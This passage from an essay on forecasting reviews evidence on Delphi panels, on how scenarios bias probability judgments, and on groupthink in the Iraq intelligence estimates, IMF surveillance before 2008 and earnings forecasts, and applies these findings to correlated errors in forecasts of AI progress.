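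The holdouts in Dalkey's groups were more accurate partly because most of them were already near the median, which tends to be a decent estimate. But this doesn't explain all of the improvement. Among students who started equally far from the median, those who were further from the truth made larger changes. Dalkey compared this to two forces acting on each answer, a "pull of the median" and a much weaker "pull of the true". He could not say how the second worked, but he supposed that the students had some relevant knowledge they hadn't used in their first answer, and that the feedback prompted them to use it. Becker found much the same pattern about fifty years later.

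The median influenced the revised answers more than the truth did, so the answers converged faster than they improved. For any given spread, the group's error was larger in the second round than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. He did not calculate error correlation, but it had almost certainly risen, as it probably did among the students whom Lorenz and colleagues tested. The errors had also become smaller, both for the typical student and for the group. But when the group's first answer was very accurate, revision tended to make it worse.

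Dalkey wanted to weaken the pull of the median without losing the benefits of a second round. One idea was to tell each person only where their answer stood in the group, for instance that 80% of answers were lower. They would know their answer was unusual but would have no number to move toward. He reported more about another approach, which was to ask for a range. One group of 30 gave a low, middle and high estimate for each quantity, and its median improved on 10 questions and got worse on only 1. That was the best result of the series, but the experiment had no control group.

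He also found a way to judge how far to trust a group's agreement. Students' ratings of their own competence did not help identify the more accurate students, but the group's average rating showed which questions it was likely to get right. Among the questions with the narrowest spread of first answers, the median was typically off by about 15% where the group felt most competent. It was off by nearly a factor of two where the group felt only slightly less competent, although the students agreed just as closely.

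### Numbers or reasons

Dalkey's experiments gave little evidence that exchanging written reasons makes a Delphi panel more accurate, though those reasons ought to distinguish a Delphi from a poll in which people watch the results come in. In his comparison with face-to-face groups, Delphi panellists exchanged reasons as well as numbers, and their answers were most accurate in the second round and became less accurate after that. In a later, direct test of reasons, students whose second answers fell outside the interquartile range explained them, and everyone read a summary before the third round. The group did no better than one that saw only numbers.

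This may have more to do with the students than with reasons in general. None of them had looked up the number of telephones in Africa, so their reasons were just more opinions. Dalkey makes this point too, and says that feeding back hard information might give a different result. A panel on AI would include people with private evidence. A Delphi panellist has to write a fact down only once for everyone to read it, unlike a member of a hidden-profile group.

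Under the usual Delphi rules, only outliers have to explain their forecasts. Nobody asks an engineer whose forecast happens to lie near the median, even if the engineer's reasoning would change everybody else's forecasts. Brown describes a variation that avoids this problem. Panellists say which facts would help them, and a researcher looks these up and circulates the answers. Brown expected this to become cumbersome with many questions, but it would give the panel evidence as well as opinions.

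### Sackman's attack

By the early 1970s, companies and governments had run hundreds of Delphi studies, but few people had asked whether the method worked. RAND commissioned a review from one of its own researchers, Sackman, who recommended in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it.

Sackman's main criticism was that the Delphi method produces conformity, which its users call consensus. He used "consensus" only for agreement that people reach by learning more and arguing about it. In his view, only the first round collects independent opinions. Panellists know that the organisers will publish a median as the result, so once they have seen the median, they have in effect seen the "correct" answer. By the third or fourth round, even stubborn dissenters may give in to spare everyone another questionnaire.

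He compared a Delphi to a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to wander. People who watch it alone give very different estimates of how far it moves, but when they hear one another's estimates, they soon agree, even though the light has not moved. They typically need about three rounds to agree, roughly as many as a Delphi panel.

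Conformity of the kind Sherif observed probably explains most of the convergence in Dalkey's experiments but little of the improvement. Unlike Sherif's subjects, Dalkey's students had correct answers to find, and their medians moved towards those answers more often than away from them. That would not happen if people were merely drifting to the median.

Long-range forecasts may resemble the judgements made in Sherif's dark room more than answers to almanac questions do. Sackman thought that one-sentence questions about complicated future events worked like inkblots, with each expert imagining a different event. He timed himself answering a Delphi questionnaire on home communications and finished its 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. He told the organiser that he had no confidence in his answers. A panellist who answers that quickly has little reason to keep an answer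 that differs from the panel's median.

Supporters of the method responded with a whole issue of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. OBrien (1978) describes the dispute in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*. Helmer called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconceptions, though he granted that many other criticisms of Delphi were fair and that it needed much more research. Twiss thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support. This objection has some merit, since Sackman had looked at about 150 studies and said himself that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. Helmer (1977), in *Problems in futures research*, defends Delphi by arguing that research on the future cannot avoid relying on expert judgement. That may well be true, and it is a reason to ask experts,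 but it doesn't tell us whether to show them the median. OBrien concluded that the method's validity was still unestablished after 25 years.

### Later counts

In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg largely sided with Sackman. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and thought that panels converged mainly because the statistics they saw pressured them to conform.

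Rowe and Wright were kinder in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They counted how often Delphi groups had outperformed the alternatives:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Tie | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups, whose members' separate answers researchers combine | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary interacting groups | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If Delphi made no difference and the studies were independent, it would win at least 12 of the 14 decided comparisons with statistical groups less than 1% of the time. The same calculation for interacting groups gives about 11%, so that result could be luck. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures, so an organiser who already uses one of those may gain nothing by switching to Delphi.

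The first row matters more here because statistical groups keep people's errors as independent as they were to begin with. If contact mainly spreads mistakes, these groups should have an advantage, but Delphi groups usually did better. The improvement in the estimates seems to have outweighed any correlation the feedback added. However, the tally counts small and large wins equally, and none of the wins involved a forecast for decades ahead whose outcome the researchers already knew.

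Rowe and Wright also caution that laboratory Delphis differ from the original idea in important ways, so their results are hard to generalise. Dalkey's students answered almanac questions from memory, while RAND's 1964 forecasting panels used specialists and had about two months between rounds. Armstrong (1999), introducing the review, adds that validation studies are few and that many do not report the panel's working conditions. It is therefore hard to tell which parts of the procedure make it accurate.

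### What feedback cannot correct

Panellists can correct one another only if somebody on the panel disagrees for a good reason. Sackman pointed out that organisers have a strong incentive to invite people they know, because acquaintances are more likely to say yes and less likely to drop out. The panellists then tend to have similar backgrounds and think alike, and they may have a stake in the technology they are forecasting. If they share a blind spot, the first median will reflect it, and seeing that median will reassure each of them that their view is normal.

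Something similar may have happened in a 1969 Delphi. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) followed up with the contributors several years later and found that their forecasts had been too optimistic and that many of them had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. The rounds evidently did not remove this shared bias, but there was no comparable group that answered only once, so nobody can tell whether the feedback made it worse.

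Inviting outsiders onto a panel may reduce correlated errors less than one would hope. In 1972, Bedford ran a Delphi on the future of communications in the home with 26 experts and 25 housewives, and found remarkably few differences between the two groups. Sackman asked his graduate students to rank the developments forecast by RAND's 1964 automation panel by when they expected them to arrive. Before any feedback, the students' rankings had a correlation of about 0.70 with the experts', although the students had the advantage of answering some six years later. Sackman took such results to mean that expertise matters little in forecasting, but they would fit equally well if everybody had picked up the same picture of the future from the same public sources. In that case, a panel of people with different backgrounds can still have highly correlated errors.

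Experts may reject the ideas of outsiders who think differently. O'Brien describes an experiment by Nutt in which groups of experts and groups of consumers drew up health plans. The experts' plans were of considerably higher quality. The consumers' plans were more innovative, but the experts found them unacceptable.

Panels can also lose their dissenters. Suppose nine people forecast 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2040, 2045 and 2055. Their median is 2032, and the middle half of their forecasts spans about 10 years. The last three are tired of writing justifications and do not return the second questionnaire. Now the median is between 2030 and 2031, and the middle half spans about 3 years, even though nobody has changed their mind. A report that gave only the final figures would present this as convergence. To compare the rounds honestly, a report would need to use the same people in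 both and include the first answers of those who left. Dropout is a problem in practice, too. Sackman mentions one study in which only 19% of the people invited answered even the first questionnaire.

### Consensus as a goal, and panels on AI

In the classic Delphi procedure, the organisers stop when another round no longer changes people's answers, so the panel can finish in stable disagreement. If they instead continue until some share of the panel agrees, the agreement results partly from their stopping rule. Holey, Feeley and colleagues observe in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* that the criteria for stopping are often subjective.

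Consensus has also become more important to the method since Dalkey's time. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a hand-picked group develops a consensus that then serves as a form of evidence. The Delphi method is considered a gold standard for consulting experts, especially in medicine. Seeking consensus is sensible when a panel of doctors is writing a guideline, since hospitals need a single one. Agreement among forecasters has no such value in itself, and anyone who uses a panel's consensus as evidence about when AI will reach some milestone needs to know how the organisers obtained it.

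RAND's 1964 panel on automation resembled today's panels on AI. Brown reports that the experts thought automation might cause serious social upheavals, after which almost everyone would accept the need to regulate it. These experts worked before there was much forecasting literature to share, whereas the organiser of an AI Delphi today would have to recruit from a field whose members have many sources in common.

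A panel like that could pass a scenario's date on to people who have never read it. For example, 16 of 20 panellists might take a date of 2029 from the same published scenario, while the other four work out 2038 for themselves. All 20 then learn that the median is 2029. If the four move halfway towards it, their forecasts will fall between 2033 and 2034, and the panel will look more united. The four may believe they have deferred to 16 separate judgements, when they have mostly deferred to one. Their forecasts improve if the scenario is right, but if it is wrong, the only independent forecasts on the panel have moved towards its mistake and the median is still 2029.

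## Experiments on how scenarios change probability judgments

People tend to think an event more likely once they have pictured it, so a scenario can change a forecast without supplying new evidence or, as a Delphi exercise does, other people's estimates. Psychologists have reported this effect since the 1970s, mostly by measuring how far a typical person's judgement moves. Whether errors become more correlated also depends on whether everyone's judgement moves in the same direction.

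### Imagining and explaining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) describes an experiment run before the 1976 US presidential election. He asked some students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

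Earlier experimenters had asked people to explain how an event might come about, and supposed that the explanation made the event more believable by supplying causal links. Carroll suspected that imagining the event was enough, because it made the event come to mind more easily. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. If he was right, a vivid story could raise a reader's probability estimate even if its arguments were weak.

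Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In the same paper, homeowners who were asked to imagine watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe, though this may owe as much to the service seeming attractive as to a subscription seeming likely.

Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), argues that people who imagine or explain a possibility temporarily assume that it is true. They ask how well it fits the evidence, look for information with it in mind, and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true, such as playing a tabletop exercise, will make them more confident in it. Someone who spends an afternoon playing through the AI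 Futures Project's scenario for April 2027, in which a superhuman coder already exists, might leave thinking a superhuman coder by that date is more likely, without having accepted any argument for it.

The effect can also improve a forecast. Carter won, so imagining his victory presumably moved students towards the truth, and imagining Ford's moved them away from it. If every student had imagined Ford winning, they would have erred in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts would not have helped. Averaging would have cancelled much of the distortion if half the class had imagined each candidate winning.

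### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

Scoblic and Tetlock's example of a war with China illustrates the conjunction fallacy, in which a more specific event seems more likely than the general one that includes it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman documented the fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They tested for it among 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

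The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second should have been lower, because relations could also break down for other reasons. Students made the same mistake about a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people in North America. They gave it a 2.2% chance on its own and 3.1% when the question mentioned a California earthquake as the cause. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Published scenarios usually don't include a less detailed version, so their readers can't make the comparison either.

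An invented AI scenario shows how large the gap can become:

1. An AI company automates most of its programming.
2. This greatly speeds up the company's research.
3. The company builds a system that outperforms its own researchers.
4. A rival country steals the system.
5. The two countries begin an AI arms race.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time finds each one likely, and may feel that the whole story is likely too. Adding a sixth step with the same 80% chance would make the story more complete but reduce its probability to 26%.

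Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together. In the AI story, an arms race is 80% likely if the theft happens. A reader who starts from that figure when judging the probability of both events may not reduce it nearly enough.

Readers can also overcorrect by rejecting the ending because the plot is improbable. The story has a 33% chance of happening as told, but two countries can start an arms race without any theft. If there is a 25% chance of an arms race when the story fails at some point, the total probability of an arms race is 33% plus a quarter of the remaining 67%, or about 50%.

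The probabilities in the Istanbul result differed by a large ratio but by only a third of a percentage point. That difference could matter a great deal to someone preparing for nuclear war, but it would hardly change a forecaster's score. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to provoke the fallacy, so their results can't show how often it happens in ordinary forecasting.

Small changes in wording greatly affected how often students made this error. When students were asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When they were asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% did so. That fell to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A scenario exercise might therefore distort players' judgments less if they imagined 100 possible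 futures and counted the ones with an arms race than if they judged how plausible the arms race seemed.

### Several scenarios instead of one

If picturing a future makes it seem more likely, picturing several different futures might make people less sure of any one of them. Planners have long hoped so, because forecasters tend to be overconfident, in that they give ranges so narrow that they miss the truth too often.

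Schoemaker argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. A detailed story makes an extreme outcome more believable than it should be, which widens a range that would otherwise be too narrow. He had experimental support, but later studies disagreed, including Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues' *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), and Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019).

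| Study | Participants | Scenarios | Comparison | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Several, on business questions they chose | Their own earlier answers | Ranges widened |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | 186 people, psychology students | One, two or none, before 50-year forecasts | People who read none | Any scenario raised confidence |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts from business and government | One, then all three or four | Their own earlier answers | No change on average after several |
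| Goodwin and colleagues | 68 business students | A best case and a worst case, or none | People who read none | No reduction in overconfidence |

Some of this disagreement may arise because the studies measured different things. Schoemaker measured the ranges people gave for quantities such as market share. Kuhn and Sniezek measured people's confidence in their forecasts separately from their uncertainty about the quantity. Conflicting scenarios left people no less confident than a single scenario did, but the number and type of scenarios did affect their uncertainty. Someone can give a wider range and be more confident in it, so both studies could be right. Schoemaker also had no control group, and his students knew more about their questions than Kuhn and Sniezek's students knew about theirs, which included Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead.

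The experiment by Goodwin and colleagues is the most useful for studying errors because they knew the right answers. They gave students charts of weekly demand for six products. The artificial figures varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast for the following week was always 125. Some students also read a pair of scenarios for each product. For one mobile phone, the first scenario described good reviews and a possible rise in demand, and the second described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

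Students without scenarios missed the correct figure by about 17 units on average. Those with scenarios missed by about 24, yet generally rated the scenarios as useful and realistic. Participants' satisfaction is therefore not reliable evidence that a scenario has helped them forecast.

The students seem to have used whichever scenario matched the latest week's demand and discounted the other. The good reviews seemed relevant when demand had just risen above its average, and the supplier's dispute when it had just fallen. Even without scenarios, people give too much weight to the last point on a chart. In Goodwin and colleagues' model, forecasts for the less erratic products moved by about 1.06 units without scenarios, and about 1.52 units with them, for every unit by which the latest figure differed from the average.

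All the students saw the same six charts, so the last point on each chart pulled their forecasts in the same direction, which makes errors correlated. Squaring the two figures suggests that the error they shared for this reason roughly doubled when they read scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues did not calculate error correlation, but it probably rose too, unless the scenarios also made students differ from one another much more. The average error did not show this increase. Forecasts were too high for some products and too low for others, and the groups did not differ significantly in overall bias.

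AI forecasters might similarly favour whichever scenario fits the latest news, the fast one after an impressive new model and the slow one after a disappointing model. Because they all follow the same news, they could all favour the same scenario in any given month, even though each had read both carefully. The comparison is imperfect, since the last point in the experiment was pure chance and a new AI model is real evidence. The forecasters' mistake would be to give that evidence too much weight because it happened to fit a scenario.

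Seeing an opposing scenario can strengthen the first scenario's effect on forecasts. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast what would follow from a given scenario. Those who had also seen a scenario with the opposite outlook made more extreme forecasts from the first and were more confident in them.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The best-known warning about scenarios comes from Philip Tetlock, who later co-founded the Good Judgment Project. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected forecasts from political and economic experts over almost twenty years. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were generally more accurate.

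Tetlock then took some of the experts through scenarios about whether Canada would break up and what would happen to Japan's economy. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes the Canadian exercise, which took place around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic question, and these added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then divided the possibilities into many combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility, and the experts gave each combination a probability. The total now averaged 158%, and for foxes it was 209%.

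In an invented example, an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it survives. The exercise then presents four ways for it to break up and five ways for it to survive. The expert pictures each one in turn, finds it fairly plausible, and gives 12% to each break-up and 22% to each survival. The probabilities now add up to 48% for break-up and 110% for survival, a total of 158%.

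Organisers often end such an exercise by asking people to adjust their answers until they add up to 100%. In the example, scaling every answer down by the same proportion gives Canada a 30% chance of breaking up (48 divided by 158). That is still 1.5 times the starting probability, because the exercise inflated the probability of a break-up more than the probability of survival. Tetlock's foxes likewise tended not to return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

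According to Econlib (2006), the experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen, and the people most affected were foxes who specialised in the subject. Specialists can presumably think of more ways for each story to come true, and foxes are more willing to take those stories seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed the odder possibilities, which made them less prone to this error on these questions. This is a problem for organisers of AI scenario exercises, because they would want to invite open-minded specialists.

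The evidence is weaker than those percentages might suggest. It covers only two subjects, Canada and Japan, and if Canada had broken up, the same exercise would have looked like a success. Tetlock also made his experts assign a probability to every branch, while the CFG and the British government did not assign any to their scenarios. Someone who reads five scenarios without being asked to rate them may be less affected, or may estimate the probabilities privately and less carefully.

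According to Collins, the book also reports that the average of the foxes' forecasts was more accurate than about 70% of individual foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. The two averages were about equally accurate. Hedgehogs held very different theories, so many of their large mistakes cancelled out. But if a scenario exercise takes all the foxes through the same branches, it is likely to inflate the probabilities they give to the same outcomes, and averaging will then remove much less of the error.

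The writer of the scenarios also decides how many of them lead to each outcome. If AI progress is fast in four scenarios and slow in one, readers get four chances to find fast progress plausible. Readers who treated the five scenarios as equally likely would all put fast progress at 80%, even if the writer had included four fast scenarios only because they raised interesting policy questions.

### The same story or different stories

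Most of these studies measured how scenarios affected individuals and did not compare people who read the same scenario with people who read different ones.

Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops in which American transport agencies asked experts to judge possible investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of shippers, carriers, planners and others similar across scenarios. The experts gave recommendations before reading anything, then read and discussed their scenario and gave recommendations again. They saw the other scenarios only later in the day.

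After one scenario, the experts at an ocean port changed 71% of their judgements, counting changes in confidence as well as in the recommendation. When an investment looked useful in an expert's scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When it looked wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who were certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgements, so a scenario may do less to align people who already hold firm views.

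People who had read the same scenario therefore tended to move in the same direction, and people who had read different scenarios could move in opposite ones. Discussion may explain part of this. The researchers classified an investment as useful or wasteful by the votes of the group that had just discussed it, and the same people then filled in the questionnaire. They may have been agreeing with colleagues, or with their own earlier votes, as much as responding to the scenario. The researchers also had no comparison group that answered twice without reading anything, so they could not tell how many judgements would have changed anyway.

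After everyone at the port workshop had seen all the scenarios, average confidence was almost the same as at the start of the day, although 69% of the judgements had changed. At another workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%. Seeing several scenarios can evidently make a plan more cautious without making the planners less confident.

The experts were recommending investments, so there were no outcomes to score their answers against. The same design could work with forecasts. Suppose twenty people each give a 30% chance to AI automating most AI research by 2030, and that reading a scenario with fast AI progress raises a person's estimate by 15 percentage points, while reading one with slow progress lowers it by 15. If all twenty read the fast scenario, their average rises to 45%. If ten read each, half say 45%, half say 15%, and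 the average stays at 30%.

Whether splitting the group between the fast and slow scenarios helps depends on what probability the evidence supports. If a well-informed forecaster would say 25%, giving everyone the fast scenario leaves the group's average 20 points too high, while splitting the group leaves it 5 points too high. If a well-informed forecaster would say 40%, the fast scenario alone leaves the average 5 points too high, while splitting the group leaves it 10 points too low. In that case the fast scenario moved everyone in the right direction, and the slow scenario offset the useful part of that shift as well as the excess. Splitting the group is a precaution for organisers who do not know which scenario is closer to the truth.

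The distortions also might not cancel exactly. Goodwin and colleagues cite findings by Newby-Clark and others that people predicting when they would finish a task concentrated on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. If the slow AI scenario lowered its readers' estimates by only 5 points, the average of the split group would rise to 35%. Goodwin and colleagues nevertheless suggest giving an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario to two independent groups, so that each scenario gets proper attention.

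The effects of scenarios on separate groups can offset each other only where the scenarios differ. If five groups each read a different one of the British government's five futures, all five could still become more confident that AI will write nearly all code by 2030.

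## Shared forecasts in intelligence, economics and banking

Intelligence agencies, economists and banks relied on shared forecasts long before AI scenario exercises existed, and the outcomes of many of those forecasts are now known. Official inquiries blamed groupthink for two of the worst failures, over Iraq's weapons and the 2008 financial crisis. The inquiries explain how a mistaken assumption spread, but a field experiment on company earnings gives better evidence of whether seeing other people's forecasts does harm. Bank stress tests are the closest equivalent to a consensus scenario, because a regulator applies the same hypothetical recession to every large bank.

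### The assumption about Iraq

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the United States invaded the following March, investigators found that almost all of this was wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) was the first major inquiry into the mistake. The WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, followed with its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

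The agencies all assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons and would expand its programmes once United Nations inspectors left. They had good reasons, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and had repeatedly lied to inspectors. They had also underestimated Iraq before and were determined not to do so again. In 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected.

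The agencies therefore erred together in one direction in 1990 and in the other in 2002. Averaging the two errors would make the agencies look less biased than they were on either occasion. The two cases suggest that errors can become correlated when forecasters all overcorrect for the same kind of mistake. AI forecasters who had all been embarrassed by forecasts of slow progress might do this even if they had never attended the same exercise.

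According to the WMD Commission, the assumption that Iraq had weapons was reasonable, but analysts stopped testing it and wanted proof that it was wrong. Nuclear analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

The assumption also affected what evidence the agencies gathered. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that officers running informants had instructions to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but not whether Iraq had any. When informants denied that Iraq had weapons, the officers tended to assume they were lying or ignorant.

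The agencies lost their best check on their views when the inspectors left Iraq in 1998. They got some feedback before the war, when inspectors returned in November 2002, a month after the estimate, and found no active weapons programmes. But many analysts thought this insignificant or took it as a sign that Iraq was good at deception.

### One source behind several judgements

Both inquiries describe a fault they call "layering", in which analysts build a new judgement on an earlier one and leave out the earlier one's uncertainty. The estimate's claims about chemical weapons came about in this way:

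1. Analysts saw a particular kind of tanker truck in satellite pictures and took it as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons work.
2. From the trucks, they inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons around in the spring of 2002.
3. From these movements, they inferred that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and had added much of its stockpile in the past year.

A later review found that the trucks were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. The satellites had also taken more than twice as many pictures of suspected weapons sites in 2002 as in 2001. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so they may have mistaken some of the additional pictures for additional activity.

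The judgement on biological weapons depended largely on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who was lying. A foreign intelligence service handled him, and no American intelligence officer had met him before the estimate. His reports also affected the judgement on chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. They changed their minds because of Curveball's reports, reasoning that a country hiding biological weapons would probably be hiding chemical ones too. A researcher who scored the estimate would count errors on two questions, even though they were largely the same error.

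Intelligence services in allied countries also gave each other false confirmation. They exchanged reports without identifying the sources, so several services could rely on one informant and each take the others' reports as support. The commission thought this was one reason Western services had seemed unanimous. The Metaculus figure in CFG's fastest scenario could mislead readers in the same way.

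### The dissent that the public did not see

In 2001, Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be for rockets, and investigators agreed with the department after the war.

The estimate attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies". Four agencies held it and two did not, but two of the four mainly collect intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted a two-two tie among the four agencies that weigh all kinds of evidence. The CIA had also gained confidence from an army intelligence centre, whose analysts thought the tubes were poor choices for rockets but later admitted that they had not known the specifications of the Iraqi rocket in question.

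The classified estimate did record the disagreements, but a public version issued at about the same time left most of them out.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Aluminium tubes | Named the Department of Energy as disagreeing | "Some" specialists disagreed |
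| Small drones | Probably for biological weapons, though the Air Force disagreed | Most analysts thought they were probably for biological weapons |
| Nuclear weapon within the decade | Probable, with a different view from the State Department's intelligence bureau | Probable |

Officials did not name the Department of Energy because Iraq could use rockets as a cover story if it learned that an American agency believed that explanation. But the public version made the agencies look more united and more certain than they were. Similarly, anyone who judges agreement among AI forecasters from what they publish can overestimate it.

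The dissenters were closer to the truth, but they shared much of the majority's view. The Department of Energy rejected the theory about the tubes but still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from that conclusion.

Janis's groupthink, in which members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves, doesn't fit this case very well. Officials wrote the estimate in three weeks instead of the usual months, mostly by assembling text from earlier papers, and the analysts met only briefly to agree on a draft. Several analysts later said more time would have improved the wording but not changed the main conclusions. Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysis, and the commission concluded that the analysts believed what they wrote. An anonymous poll would probably have given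 much the same answer as the meeting did.

### The IMF before the financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its members' economies for signs of trouble. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) reviews this monitoring from 2004 to 2007. Its main finding, as quoted in Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011), is that the IMF did not see the crisis coming because of "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture" and a general belief that a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely. In the summer of 2008, the IMF's management was still confident that the United States had avoided a hard landing.

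The IMF was supposed to provide a second opinion on its members' policies. But according to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the IMF's views on the United States paralleled those of the Federal Reserve, even when strains in the housing market were evident. After house prices began to fall, the IMF still expected no serious effects on the financial system or on other countries. A finance ministry that consulted both institutions would have thought it had two independent opinions, although the second added little to the first.

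Economists at the IMF and the Federal Reserve could have reached the same conclusion separately by using similar models, so their agreement doesn't show that the IMF copied the Federal Reserve. The inquiry found that the IMF had relied largely on traditional macroeconomic analysis and missed the risks building up inside the financial system. If a standard model leaves out how banks fail, everyone who uses it will miss the same danger, even if they work independently.

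There was dissent inside the IMF too. In 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned a conference of central bankers that changes in finance might have made a catastrophic meltdown more likely. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's summary of the inquiry, *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011), nevertheless describes the IMF's main message in those years as overconfident. Rajan's seniority evidently did not ensure that his warning reached the IMF's public forecasts.

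In their reply to the inquiry, IMF staff (2011) listed new work on early warnings and on how trouble spreads between countries. They said the larger challenge was to bring this work into frank discussion, "at least in private when it is not possible to do so in public". The IMF has good reason to be careful, because a public warning about a country's banks could start a run on them. But this caution can make institutions' published forecasts more alike than their staff's beliefs. A study of error correlation that used only official AI forecasts would have the same problem.

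### How often consensus misleads

Governments order inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so inquiries can't show how often consensus misleads. Suppose intelligence agencies write 100 estimates. They agree on 90 and get 9 of those wrong. They disagree on the other 10, and the majority view is wrong on 3. An inquiry into all 12 failures would find that the agencies had agreed in 9 of them. Yet the consensus was wrong only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the majority view when the agencies disagreed.

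The WMD Commission also examined a success: the agencies had correctly assessed Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, partly because they had found new ways of gathering intelligence. One success is not enough to estimate a rate, but it fits the commission's view that poor evidence was a principal cause of the failure in Iraq. Senate staff tried to reduce hindsight by setting aside postwar findings until they had finished analysing the earlier documents. That helps in judging each document fairly, but the committee had still chosen the case because it was a failure.

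### Hiding other people's earnings forecasts

Estimize is a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Until late 2015, users could look at a page showing the site's average forecast and everyone's individual forecasts before entering their own. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 38,115 of these forecasts. Users who had looked at the page gave less weight to their private information. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of users who had not looked, but averages that included more of their forecasts were less accurate.

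People who look at others' forecasts may differ from people who don't, perhaps because they know less about the company. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with the site in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, randomly chosen users saw a version of the page that hid the other forecasts. The researchers paired each of these "blind" forecasts with an ordinary one that another user had made within 24 hours. Once blind users had entered a forecast, they could see the full page and revise their number.

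| Comparison | Individual accuracy | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Blind forecasts and other users' ordinary forecasts, 103 announcements | Ordinary forecasts were closer by about 0.2 cents a share | The blind average was closer 62 times |
| Blind forecasts and the same users' revised forecasts, 13 announcements | Revised forecasts had smaller errors for 10 companies | The blind average was closer 10 times and the revised average twice, with one tie |

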